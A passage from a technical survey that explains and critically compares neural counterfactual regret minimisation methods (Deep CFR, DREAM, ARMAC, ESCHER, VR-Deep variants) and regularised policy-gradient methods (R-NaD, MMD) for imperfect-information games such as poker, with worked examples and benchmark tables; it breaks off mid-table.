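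The average is also easier for a network to learn. The weight c(s) is a product of many probabilities and can be tiny late in a game, so cumulative regrets vary over many orders of magnitude, while advantages stay on the scale of the payoffs.

Step 3 handles the reach weighting for the average policy. The program tries all the traverser's actions but samples the opponent's, so it visits one of the opponent's information states more often when the opponent's own policy is more likely to lead there. NFSP gets the same effect by recording its best-response games, but it stores only one action per decision, while Deep CFR stores the probability of every action.

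Deep CFR's one change to regret matching is that when no action has a positive predicted advantage, it plays the action with the highest prediction instead of choosing uniformly at random.

### What the theorem covers

Brown and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − ρ, a player's average regret after T iterations of K passes each is at most

(1 + √2/√(ρK)) × Δ × N × √A / √T + 4N × √(A × Δ × ε)

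The first term is essentially the bound for external sampling and shrinks as training continues. The second comes from the networks' error, and ε is the largest amount by which a network's average squared error on the memory exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve. This term does not depend on T, so more iterations cannot remove it, but the errors of successive networks do not accumulate either. Making the second term ten times smaller requires reducing ε by a factor of a hundred.

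The bound is too loose to be useful for a large game, because both terms are multiplied by the number of information states. In flop hold'em, each player has around half a billion information states. Even with an excess error of one trillionth, the second term would be on the order of 10,000 big blinds per hand, while a player can lose only about seven.

The proof also covers a simpler algorithm than the one Brown and colleagues ran, with memories that never fill up and no linear weighting. It bounds the regret of the policies used in training, so any error in the average-policy network is additional. The support for limited memories, linear weighting and the average-policy network is therefore experimental.

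### The poker experiments

Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em. Their network had 98,948 weights and received only the cards and the betting history. Each iteration used 10,000 passes through the game, and each memory held up to 40 million records.

"Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization" compares Deep CFR with tabular linear CFR on abstractions of different sizes, which group hands using features designed by poker specialists. Deep CFR reached about the same exploitability as an abstraction with 3.6 million groups after visiting far fewer positions. It also needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than an abstraction that merges only equivalent hands, such as identical flushes in different suits. Much of this advantage disappears in computing time, because training and running networks is slower than looking up values in a table.

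Deep CFR reached 37 mbb/g in this game, and NFSP reached 47. These figures are sums of the two players' losses, so they correspond to exploitabilities of 18.5 and 23.5 mbb/g as defined here. Deep CFR also used fewer samples than NFSP, though the difference in running time was smaller.

Limit hold'em was too large for an exploitability comparison, so Brown and colleagues played matches instead. The opponents were NFSP and tabular solutions of three abstractions. All results are in mbb/g, with a margin of ±2:

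| Player | Against NFSP | Against Deep CFR | Against 3.3 million groups | Against 33 million groups | Against 330 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFSP | – | −43 | −40 | −49 | −55 |
| Deep CFR | +43 | – | +6 | −6 | −11 |

Deep CFR beat the smallest abstraction and lost narrowly to the others. For comparison, Polaris, a program that used abstractions of up to about 300 million groups, beat professional players by about 52 mbb/g in 2007. That margin is far larger than Deep CFR's loss to an abstraction of similar size, although the two matches are not directly comparable.

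Limit hold'em was already essentially solved by then, so the new result was that a neural form of CFR worked in a large game without any expert grouping of hands.

### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Brown and colleagues also changed one part of Deep CFR at a time in flop hold'em:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Continue training the old network instead of starting from scratch | Final exploitability about 50% higher |
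| Choose uniformly when no action has positive regret | Final exploitability about 50% higher |
| Keep only the latest records instead of a reservoir | Exploitability starts to rise once the memory is full |
| Remove the linear weighting | Slower, but similar final exploitability |
| Fewer passes per iteration | Slower, but the same final exploitability |
| Fewer training steps per network | Same speed, but higher final exploitability |

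The last two rows match the two terms of the theorem. More iterations can make up for the noisier data that comes from fewer passes, but not for the error left by a poorly trained network. A larger network lowered the final exploitability, up to a certain size.

Brown and colleagues suspect that a continuously trained network gets stuck in a poor solution as its targets change. Deep CFR needs its reservoir as much as NFSP does, for a similar reason. Without it, the network would forget the regrets from early iterations, which CFR must include in its totals.

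### Single Deep CFR

Deep CFR makes two approximations, one when it predicts advantages and another when it imitates the average policy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes the second. Single Deep CFR saves the advantage network from every iteration. Before each game, it samples one of these networks, choosing the one from iteration t with probability proportional to t, and plays the whole game by regret matching on that network's predicted advantages.

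Single Deep CFR plays each game with one saved policy, so it does not need to calculate reach weights. Steinberger proved that it reproduces the linear average exactly if the advantage networks are exact. Deep CFR has no such guarantee even with perfect networks, because a finite number of passes can miss information states and a finite memory cannot hold every probability in the right proportion.

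Saving so many networks is practical because they are small. Each takes under 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 of them would fit in 10 gigabytes. In Steinberger's largest experiment, the saved networks took 120 megabytes on disk, while during training Deep CFR needed about 25 gigabytes of memory for each player's policy memory.

That experiment used a version of flop hold'em with five shared cards instead of three. Both methods used the same advantage networks, so any difference came from the averaging alone. In matches of three million hands, Single Deep CFR clearly beat Deep CFR, both before and after the policy memories filled up at iteration 120. The two strategies differed more the further a hand went. The average difference between their probabilities, summed over the actions, was 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 at the sixth. Information states late in a hand are reached less often, so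 the average-policy network has less data on them.

Single Deep CFR was also less exploitable than Deep CFR on Leduc, although Steinberger had chosen networks and memories large enough to favour Deep CFR. The gap nearly closed in a larger variant with 12 ranks and up to six bets per round. Steinberger attributes this to small errors in the probabilities revealing less about a player's hand when there are 12 possible ranks instead of three.

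When the method kept only a random sample of its networks, up to 1,000, exploitability leveled off and oscillated. Playing a game takes only one network, but computing the full average policy at an information state requires running all of them, which typically takes a few seconds in poker on an ordinary processor.

### How much the comparison with NFSP proves

The 2019 results were good evidence that Deep CFR was stronger than NFSP in limit poker. The gap in flop hold'em was only 10 mbb/g, but the standard deviation across five runs of Deep CFR was 2.25 mbb/g. In limit hold'em, the margin was more than 20 times its stated uncertainty.

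Brown and colleagues ran the NFSP baseline themselves, which could have favored their own method, but they made a reasonable effort to get good results from NFSP. They gave it the same network as Deep CFR and, in flop hold'em, reported its best result from a search over settings. On Leduc, their version was substantially less exploitable than the one Heinrich and Silver originally reported. Still, they chose parts of the network design by training on precomputed equilibrium policies for flop hold'em, so both methods had a network suited to that game.

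The narrow range of games is a bigger limitation. Both games were forms of limit hold'em in which a player has at most three actions. External sampling tries all of them, so a player who acts six times in a game creates at most 3⁶ = 729 branches. With ten actions there could be a million, and Steinberger expected the method to become impractical at that point. The comparison also favours Deep CFR by giving it more information, because external sampling needs a simulator that can return to an earlier position, while NFSP learns from complete games. The comparison did not include PSRO.

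Brown and colleagues wrote that fictitious play converges more slowly than CFR in practice. Ganzfried (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games*, objects that their evidence concerns two particular neural versions in two-player poker, and that the ranking may not hold for other versions of the algorithms or for other games.

To test the algorithms themselves, Ganzfried ran both without neural networks on randomly generated payoff tables. For each size of two-player zero-sum game, he generated 10,000 tables with payoffs between 0 and 1 and ran each algorithm for 10,000 iterations. The error is the most that either player could gain by changing policy:

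| Actions per player | Average error, CFR | Average error, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00139 | 0.00133 |
| 5 | 0.00239 | 0.00261 |
| 10 | 0.00282 | 0.00464 |

Fictitious play was slightly better with three actions, and CFR was better with five and ten. All three differences were statistically significant. With ten actions, fictitious play's error was about 65% larger than CFR's, and the trend suggests that CFR's advantage grows with the size of the game. Ganzfried accepts that CFR is better in two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play won or tied in all his tests with more players or non-zero-sum payoffs, but neither algorithm is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in those games.

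These experiments support the direction of Brown and colleagues' claim for two-player zero-sum games, but they don't establish it for games like poker. Each player in a payoff table makes a single choice, so CFR reduces to plain regret matching and its handling of separate information states is not tested. Ganzfried also tested the original form of CFR, whereas Deep CFR approximates the faster linear form.

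Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In a Kuhn poker test in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fictitious play was stuck at an exploitability of 0.33 after 2,000 iterations, even though Robinson's theorem guarantees that it converges in this game. The survey's implementation computed best responses as if the opponent were equally likely to hold each card, regardless of the opponent's actions, so it was not responding to the opponent's actual policy.

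### Why Deep CFR cannot use the fastest forms of CFR

Deep CFR can imitate only some versions of CFR, because in every iteration it recomputes its totals from a memory of past samples. This works for plain and linear CFR, whose totals are weighted sums, but not for the faster variants that modify the previous total before adding to it (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*).

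CFR+, for example, resets every negative total to zero. If an action has a regret of −5 in one iteration and 2 in the next, its total is −3 under plain CFR and 2 under CFR+. If the order is reversed, the total is still −3 under plain CFR but 0 under CFR+. A network trained on the average of all the samples has the same output in both cases, so it cannot reproduce CFR+.

Another reason Brown and colleagues chose linear CFR is that most of the faster variants cope poorly with approximation errors. Xu and colleagues avoid storing past regrets by training each network on new samples and the previous network's output. They designed this change for learning from complete games without a simulator.

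## Neural CFR from played games alone

Deep CFR's external sampling needs a simulator that the program can rewind. Some environments only run forwards, and in a game like Stratego a player has too many possible moves to try them all. Outcome sampling is model-free and needs only complete played games. However, each game shows the result of only one action per decision, so the regret estimates are very noisy. The neural methods in this section differ mainly in how they reduce that noise.

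### How outcome sampling works

In each game, the program updates one player. With probability ε this player picks a random action, and otherwise follows the current policy π. Together these two rules make up the sampling policy ξ, and the random part ensures that the program eventually tries everything. The opponent follows its own current policy. If the game ends with a payoff of u, the estimated counterfactual value of the action a taken at information state s is

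u × (probability that π makes the player's choices after a) / (probability that ξ makes all the player's choices in this game)

Every action the player did not take at s gets an estimate of zero. The division, known as importance weighting, makes up for those zeros by giving rarely sampled games more weight, so the estimates are correct on average. The probabilities of the opponent's actions and of chance events cancel out. As Lanctot and colleagues point out, the program can therefore learn by playing against the opponent without access to the opponent's policy.

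The weights grow quickly with the length of the game. Suppose a player makes ten decisions with three actions each and samples every action with probability 1/3. Any particular sequence of choices comes up once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 games. If that sequence always wins 1, the estimate for its last action is 59,049 when the sequence comes up and 0 in all other games. The average is 1, which is correct, but it takes millions of games to get close to it:

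| Decisions in the game | Multiplier on the payoff | Standard deviation of one estimate | Games needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 200 |
| 5 | 243 | 16 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 243 | 5.9 million |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 59,049 | 350 billion |

External sampling would go through all 59,049 sequences in a single pass. Outcome sampling plays one of them and multiplies the payoff by 59,049.

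The regret bound of Lanctot and colleagues for outcome sampling contains the factor 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any complete game. In the example this factor is at least 59,049. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, matching the guarantee for external sampling could take 3.5 billion times as many iterations. However, each iteration is much faster. On seven-card Goofspiel it took 150 microseconds, a thousandth of the time external sampling took.

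A table can handle this noise because it keeps a separate total for each information state, and the errors average out over many visits. In a large game, a neural network rarely gets two samples from the same information state, and all its outputs depend on the same weights. With a squared-error loss, an error of 59,049 also adds 3.5 billion times as much to the loss as an error of 1, so a single rare game can dominate a training step. The scale of the targets also varies within a game. If the current policy in the example is uniformly random, the multiplier is 3 at the first decision and 59,049 at the tenth.

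### DREAM: subtracting a learned baseline

One remedy is to guess the value of each action in advance, and use the sampled game only to correct this guess, called a baseline. Suppose an action is worth exactly 1 and the player samples it with probability 1/3. Without a baseline, the estimate is 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 2. With a baseline of 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 + (1 − 0.9) × 3 = 1.2 when the player takes the action and 0.9 otherwise. The average is still 1, but the variance falls to 0.02. A perfect baseline would remove this noise, but a bad one can increase it.

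*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to tabular CFR. The method works backwards from the end of the game, so each improved estimate feeds into the decision before it. On Leduc, it needed 250 times fewer iterations than ordinary sampling to reach the same quality. It also made CFR+ work well with sampling for the first time. Its baselines depended on what one player could observe. *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) reduced the variance further with baselines that keep dissimilar positions separate.

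Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, replaced the table of baselines with a neural network, Q. At a position h, where the player's information state is s, the estimate for each action is

v(h, a) = Q(h, a) + [v(h′) − Q(h, a)] / ξ(s, a), if the player took a and reached position h′

v(h, a) = Q(h, a), for every other action

The value v(h) of a position is the average of v(h, a) over the actions, weighted by the current policy, or the payoff if the game is over. The difference v(h, a) − v(h) is the sampled advantage, which DREAM uses to train an advantage network, as Deep CFR does. (Steinberger and colleagues print a minus sign before the fraction, apparently by mistake, since the tabular formula has a plus.) Q takes both players' information states as input, which is allowed because only training uses Q.

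The baseline reduces the noise from choices made after s, but DREAM must still correct for the choices that led to s. It does this by dividing each record's training loss by the probability that the player's sampled choices reach s. Its regret bound therefore contains the term (A/ε)ᵈ, for A actions and d decisions. With three actions, ten decisions and ε = 0.6, this term is about 10 million, however good the baseline is.

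DREAM matched Single Deep CFR on Leduc, although Single Deep CFR used external sampling. DREAM needed about a hundredth as many samples as NFSP, but it did poorly without its baseline. In flop hold'em, DREAM reached far lower exploitability than NFSP after several days of training.

The flop hold'em figures are lower bounds. For each one, Steinberger and colleagues trained a DQN opponent against the frozen policy and then played a million hands, which took 12 hours on six processors. They ran NFSP with the settings Heinrich and Silver chose for limit hold'em, so it may have been at a disadvantage. Both test games are also short (a hand of flop hold'em has at most 14 actions, including the deals), so these experiments barely test what happens when the weights become very large.

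### ARMAC: replaying past policies

A second remedy is to estimate the missing values with a network and drop the importance weights. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) does this with ARMAC, a method that saves past policies instead of past data. Before each game, ARMAC picks an earlier iteration at random, and the opponent plays that iteration's policy. The player it is updating explores with a mixture of old and recent policies.

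A value network, the critic, takes both players' information as input and estimates the value of every action under the policies of the chosen iteration. ARMAC subtracts the average value from each action's value to get its advantage, and an advantage network learns the average advantage over all past iterations. Because the critic also estimates values for actions the player did not take, ARMAC does not need to divide by small probabilities.

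Gruslys and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, this average equals CFR's cumulative regret divided by a number that is the same for every action at an information state, so regret matching gives the same policy as CFR. The player's own exploration does not distort the average, because it changes how often an information state comes up but not the probability of each hidden position within it.

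The method reduces noise but adds bias. If the critic is wrong about a position, playing more games does not average out the error, and in a large game the critic has to estimate the value of positions it was not trained on. ARMAC also has to keep old networks, and it stores a random sample of 1,024 of them.

ARMAC's best runs reached exploitabilities of 0.09 on Leduc, 0.05 on Liar's Dice and 0.25 on five-card Goofspiel. These results were better than NFSP's on Liar's Dice and worse on Goofspiel. ARMAC clearly beat a neural CFR method with importance weights on all three games. However, that method trained on about a tenth as many examples per iteration as the comparable program in the DREAM experiments, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from importance weights.

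Gruslys and colleagues also trained ARMAC on no-limit hold'em with four betting options, which has about 4 × 10¹³ information states. They tested it with local best response (LBR), which searches a short way ahead for weaknesses. ARMAC beat the version of LBR that could use all four options by 519 ± 81 chips per hand. But after 18 days of training on one graphics processor, it lost 46 ± 26 chips per hand to a version that could only fold or call. The large win mostly reflects LBR's weakness when it may bet, but the loss shows that ARMAC was still exploitable.

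### ESCHER: a fixed sampling policy

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, also use a value network in place of importance weights, but they do not replay old policies. In each iteration, ESCHER trains a network q on games between the current policies to estimate the value of every action at every position. It then plays separate games to collect regrets. At each of the updated player's information states, the estimated regret is

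r̂(s, a) = q(h, a) − Σ π(s, a′) × q(h, a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′. This is the value of the action minus the value of the current policy, with no division and no use of the game's final payoff.

In these games, the opponent follows its current policy, but the updated player follows a sampling policy that stays fixed throughout training. With an exact value network, the regret that ESCHER records at s is on average w(s) × r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the true regret and w(s) is the probability that the fixed policy's choices lead to s. Because w(s) is the same in every iteration, it multiplies every action's total regret at s by the same constant, which cancels in regret matching. If the player sampled from the current policy instead, w(s) would change between iterations, and the totals would give some iterations too much weight.

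McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the regret estimates over the first five iterations. They also tested two hybrids, one that adds DREAM's correction from the sampled game and one that adds the importance weights:

| Game | ESCHER | ESCHER with DREAM's correction | ESCHER with importance weights | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
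| 4x4 Dark Hex | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| 5x5 Dark Hex | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Variance does not measure bias, so a network that always gave the same wrong answer would have zero variance. In tabular experiments on Leduc, Battleship and Liar's Dice, a version of ESCHER with exact values had far less variance than DREAM but similar exploitability. McAleer and colleagues conjecture that variance matters more for neural networks, because it makes their training unstable.

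The neural versions played each other in larger games. ESCHER was about level with DREAM and NFSP on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and beat both on 5x5 Dark Hex. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, it won over 90% of its games against each, but this is weak evidence that ESCHER plays well, because DREAM and NFSP did no better than random play. All the networks received only the current observation, not the game's history, and McAleer and colleagues did not expect any of them to play well. DREAM also trained each network for only 500 steps instead of the usual 4,000, to avoid running out of memory.

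ESCHER's main weakness is its poor coverage of the game. McAleer and colleagues used a fixed policy that chooses uniformly at random, so most games follow lines that no competent player would choose. In the ten-decision example, a particular sensible line comes up once in 59,049 games. ESCHER played 1,000 such games per player in each iteration, so it would visit that line about once every 59 iterations. Poor coverage loosens the regret bound, which grows in proportion to 1 over the smallest w(s). Rudolph and colleagues, who found ESCHER uncompetitive on all five of their games, also criticise its coverage.

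The proof allows any fixed policy that gives every action some probability, and McAleer and colleagues suggest looking for better ones. But choosing a fixed policy that concentrates on sensible play requires knowing what sensible play is before training begins. ESCHER also plays one set of games to train its value network and another to collect regrets, which makes it less efficient than a method that uses the same games for both.

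### The VR-Deep variants

DREAM and ESCHER, like Deep CFR, imitate only the slower forms of CFR. Xu and colleagues developed two model-free methods, VR-DeepDCFR+ and VR-DeepPDCFR+, that imitate faster tabular variants. To reduce variance (the "VR" in the names), they use DREAM's baseline rather than ESCHER's estimator, because ESCHER needs accurate values and so takes longer to train.

Training each network partly on the previous network's output, as Xu and colleagues do, is called bootstrapping. An earlier method, in *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020), also used bootstrapping, moving each value estimate towards the estimate for the next information state. In VR-DeepDCFR+, the bootstrapping runs from one iteration to the next. The training target for the network R in iteration t is

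max(Rₜ₋₁(s, a), 0) × (t − 1)ᵅ / [(t − 1)ᵅ + 1] + sampled advantage of a

The maximum sets negative totals to zero, as in CFR+, so an action that starts to look good can return to the policy immediately. The fraction discounts old totals. With α = 2, it is 1/2 in the second iteration, 4/5 in the third and 0.99 in the eleventh, so it mainly reduces the influence of the earliest, nearly random policies. Discounting eventually shrinks a positive total from the first iteration to about 27% of its value. The program empties its advantage memory after each iteration but still needs a reservoir buffer for the average policy.

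VR-DeepPDCFR+ adds a prediction of the next iteration's advantages. It trains a second network on the latest iteration's advantages alone and assumes that the next ones will be similar. Suppose the total advantages are 4 for betting and 1 for checking, and the latest iteration's were −3 and 1. Ordinary regret matching bets four times in five. If the latest advantages came up again, the totals would be 1 and 2, so the predictive version (ignoring the discount) bets only one time in three.

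Both methods add up unweighted advantages, while CFR first multiplies them by the weight c(s). Leaving out the weight makes the targets easier for a network to fit, but the totals can differ from CFR's. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 when c(s) is 0.1, and an advantage of −1 in the next iteration, when c(s) is 0.9. Without clipping or discounting, the total regret is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so CFR would avoid the action, but the total advantage is 2 − 1 = +1.

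Xu and colleagues describe their approach as a weighted form of CFR. They prove what the sampled targets equal on average, but not that the algorithm converges to equilibrium, so the case for the algorithm rests on experiments.

### How strong is the evidence for the VR-Deep variants?

Xu and colleagues first measured exploitability on eight small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc, and two sizes each of Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. The largest has 81,027 information states. They compared their methods with NFSP, DREAM, OS-DeepCFR (Deep CFR with outcome sampling) and two policy-gradient methods from 2018, QPG and RPG. Each algorithm played 10 million games with each of four random seeds.

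The VR-Deep variants converged faster than OS-DeepCFR and DREAM on most of the games, and the neural CFR methods generally converged faster than NFSP. QPG and RPG reached an exploitability of 0.01 on Kuhn poker but did poorly on the larger games. Xu and colleagues also removed each part of VR-DeepPDCFR+ in turn on four of the games. It did worse when it fitted regrets instead of advantages, imitated plain or linear CFR, or left out the baseline.

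The comparison favours the new methods somewhat. Xu and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the discounting settings and kept those with the lowest final exploitability, while the other algorithms mostly used published settings. Even in the largest game, the 10 million games played amount to more than 100 per information state, so the results do not show how well the networks generalise.

The larger test was flop hold'em. After training on 100 million games, each neural CFR program played 20,000 hands against five rule-based opponents with different styles, such as one that raises aggressively with many hands and one that rarely raises. These opponents estimate their chance of winning as if the other player could hold any cards, regardless of the betting so far. The table gives average winnings per hand, where 100 chips are one big blind:

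| Program | Chips per hand | In mbb/g |
|---|---|---|
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | 11.6 ± 1.2 | 116 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | 11.3 ± 0.9 | 113 |
| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 | −20 |
| OS-DeepCFR | −7.8 ± 1.4 | −78 |

The new methods clearly did better than the two older ones against these opponents, but the prediction step made no measurable difference. OS-DeepCFR's loss also gives a rough lower bound of 78 mbb/g on its exploitability, assuming each side took each seat equally often. The original Deep CFR, with external sampling, had an exploitability of 18.5 mbb/g in this game. The two programs also differed in network size and training, so the gap isn't due to sampling alone, but it suggests that the OS-DeepCFR baseline was weak.

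Xu and colleagues did not measure exploitability in flop hold'em, even approximately, although Steinberger and colleagues had done so for DREAM in 2020. The four programs did not play one another either. The experiments also left out tuned versions of PPO and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a newer policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and rewards randomness. Rudolph and colleagues found both far stronger than the older game-theoretic methods they tested, so the poor results of QPG and RPG are weak evidence against policy gradients in general.

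## Regularised policy gradients

Neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR all have to combine many past policies into an average or a mixture. A fourth approach keeps plain self-play but damps its cycling by penalising deviation from a reference policy, so that players can use the final network directly.

### Regret and the policy gradient

A policy network usually gives each action a score, and an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. A policy-gradient method plays games, estimates each action's advantage, and raises the scores of actions whose advantage is positive. This advantage is CFR's instantaneous regret without the weight c(s).

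In 2018, Srinivasan and colleagues used this link to design QPG and RPG, the two methods that did poorly in Xu and colleagues' tests. QPG uses estimated values to update every action at a visited information state, while RPG lowers the sum of the positive advantages there. CFR's guarantee does not carry over directly, because a policy-gradient learner rarely visits information states that its own choices avoid, whereas c(s) does not depend on those choices.

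The ordinary gradient also changes an action's score in proportion to the action's probability, so an action that the policy has almost dropped recovers slowly. If paper has a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 1, a step of size 1 raises its score by only 0.001. Neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), a method from 2020, leaves out the probability and raises the score by 1. With small steps, the policy then follows the replicator dynamics, a learning process from evolutionary game theory:

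rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [q(a) − average of q under π]

Here q(a) is the expected payoff of action a. NeuRD reacts faster to a changing opponent but still cycles. Perolat and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learning rule that includes the replicator dynamics as a special case keeps returning close to its starting point.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

Perolat and colleagues also showed that several changes to the rewards make the learning rule converge, although to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. They could then recover the original game's equilibrium if it gives every action some probability. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues developed this idea into regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm behind the Stratego program DeepNash, in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

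R-NaD repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. A player who takes action a pays α × log[π(a)/ρ(a)] to the opponent, where ρ is the reference policy and α sets the strength of the penalty.
2. Let both players learn by the replicator dynamics until their policies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference, and start again.

Suppose the reference policy plays rock half the time and the current policy plays it 90% of the time. With α = 0.2, each choice of rock lowers the player's reward by 0.2 × log(1.8) = 0.12. This penalty grows as the policy plays rock more often, which slows the swing towards rock. The opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum.

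Step 2 has a single fixed point, where learning stops and π(a) is proportional to ρ(a) × exp(q(a)/α). The proof uses a measure of distance to this point that decreases throughout learning. The fixed point is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, but the sequence of fixed points converges to one.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the process with matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Both references start with heads at 99.9%, and α is 0.2. They report the first fixed point, and applying the formula again gives the later ones:

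| Stage | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| First fixed point | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Second fixed point | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Third fixed point | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Fourth fixed point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The neural version learns from complete games. It changes the reward at every turn, trains a network to estimate values, and updates the policy with NeuRD. After a fixed number of training steps, it treats the current policy as an approximate fixed point and gradually shifts the penalty towards this new reference. The user must therefore choose the phase length as well as α and the learning rate.

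### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, moved the penalty from the rewards to the policy update. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), each player's next policy at an information state is the π that maximises

Σ π(a) × q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ)

The sum runs over the actions, and πₜ is the current policy. KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a)/ρ(a)] is a measure of difference that is zero when the two policies are identical. The three terms do the following:

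- The expected payoff pulls the policy towards actions that currently earn more.
- The penalty with strength α pulls it towards the reference policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often the uniform policy.
- The penalty with strength 1/η keeps it close to the current policy, so η is the step size.

For a list of discrete actions, the maximum has an exact formula. At the maximum, the quantity q(a) − α log[π(a)/ρ(a)] − (1/η) log[π(a)/πₜ(a)] must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would help. Solving for π(a) gives

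πₜ₊₁(a) is proportional to [ πₜ(a) × exp(η q(a)) × ρ(a)^(αη) ]^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0, the update multiplies each probability by exp(η q(a)) and rescales, which is a discrete-time version of the replicator dynamics. With α above zero, the exponent 1/(1+αη) flattens the policy, and the magnet's factor pulls it towards ρ.

### Why step size must match regularisation

In rock-paper-scissors, we can calculate when the damping is strong enough. Suppose both players use the same policy, close to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and let d be the vector of its three small deviations from 1/3. These deviations determine the vector q of payoffs for the three actions. For example, if rock is slightly too common, paper earns a little and scissors loses a little. The vector q is perpendicular to d and √3 times as long.

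Near the uniform policy, the logarithm of each probability changes by about three times its deviation. The uniform magnet affects every action equally, so the update becomes

new d = (d + η q/3) / (1 + αη)

The payoff step is at right angles to the deviation, like a step along the tangent of a circle, and therefore always ends slightly further out. By Pythagoras, it lengthens d by a factor of √(1 + η²/3), and the magnet then divides the length by 1 + αη. The deviation shrinks only if

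1 + η²/3 < (1 + αη)²

The table gives the factor by which each update multiplies the deviation:

| Step size η | No regularisation | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.007 | 0.968 |
| 0.6 | 1.058 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 1.155 | 0.962 |
| 2 | 1.528 | 1.091 |

Without regularisation, the policy spirals outwards at every step size. With regularisation strength α = 0.2, it spirals inwards at step size η = 1 but outwards at η = 2, and the threshold is about η = 1.36. The deviation shrinks fastest when η is 3α. Weaker regularisation needs smaller steps, and at α = 0.01 the threshold falls to 0.06.

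### The price of a fixed magnet

A uniform magnet does not change the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, which is already uniform, but it shifts the result in games whose equilibrium is not uniform. With a fixed uniform magnet, MMD approaches a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player maximises expected payoff plus α times the entropy of their policy, a measure of its randomness.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a version of matching pennies that shows the shift. Player 1 wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium both players choose heads two times in three. Solving the regularised game for different values of α gives:

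| α | Player 1 plays heads | Player 2 plays heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.123 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

A learner can remove the bias by lowering α during training (annealing) or by moving the magnet gradually toward the current policy. Sokota and colleagues tested both methods, using tables and exact payoffs, on Kuhn poker, Leduc, a small version of Dark Hex and Liar's Dice with four-sided dice. For annealing, they lowered α and η together in proportion to 1/√t. For the moving magnet, they held α at 1 and η at 0.1 and blended 5% of the new policy into the magnet at each step.

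Both versions did about as well as CFR or better, but CFR+ did best. The moving magnet sometimes converged much faster than annealing. On Leduc, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the method of Perolat and colleagues had needed about 200,000. But when the algorithms learned only from sampled games and used no baseline to reduce noise, outcome-sampling CFR generally beat MMD.

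### How PPO resembles MMD

PPO is the most common policy-gradient method in deep reinforcement learning. Its objective has a counterpart for each term in MMD with a uniform magnet, as Rudolph and colleagues point out:

| Purpose | MMD | PPO with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the payoff | Σ π(a) × q(a) | Estimated advantage of the sampled action × π(a)/πₜ(a) |
| Keep play random | −α × KL(π, uniform) | α × entropy of π |
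| Limit the update | −(1/η) × KL(π, πₜ) | No extra credit once π(a)/πₜ(a) leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε |

On average, PPO's payoff term equals MMD's up to a constant. PPO samples each action with probability πₜ(a), which cancels the πₜ(a) in the ratio and leaves Σ π(a) × advantage. The randomness terms agree exactly up to a constant, because KL(π, uniform) equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy of π.

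PPO and MMD differ only in how they limit the update. With ε = 0.2 and an old probability of 0.5, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 0.6. This cap does not depend on the size of the advantage, whereas MMD moves further when the payoffs differ more. An earlier form of PPO used a KL penalty like MMD's but with the two policies swapped, KL(πₜ, π). Sokota and colleagues cite experiments on simulated robots in which the order made little difference.

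They built their deep version of MMD by modifying an existing PPO program, yet the two performed very differently in self-play. The table shows results after 10 million steps, using the winnings of a DQN opponent trained against each policy as a lower bound on exploitability:

| Policy | Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
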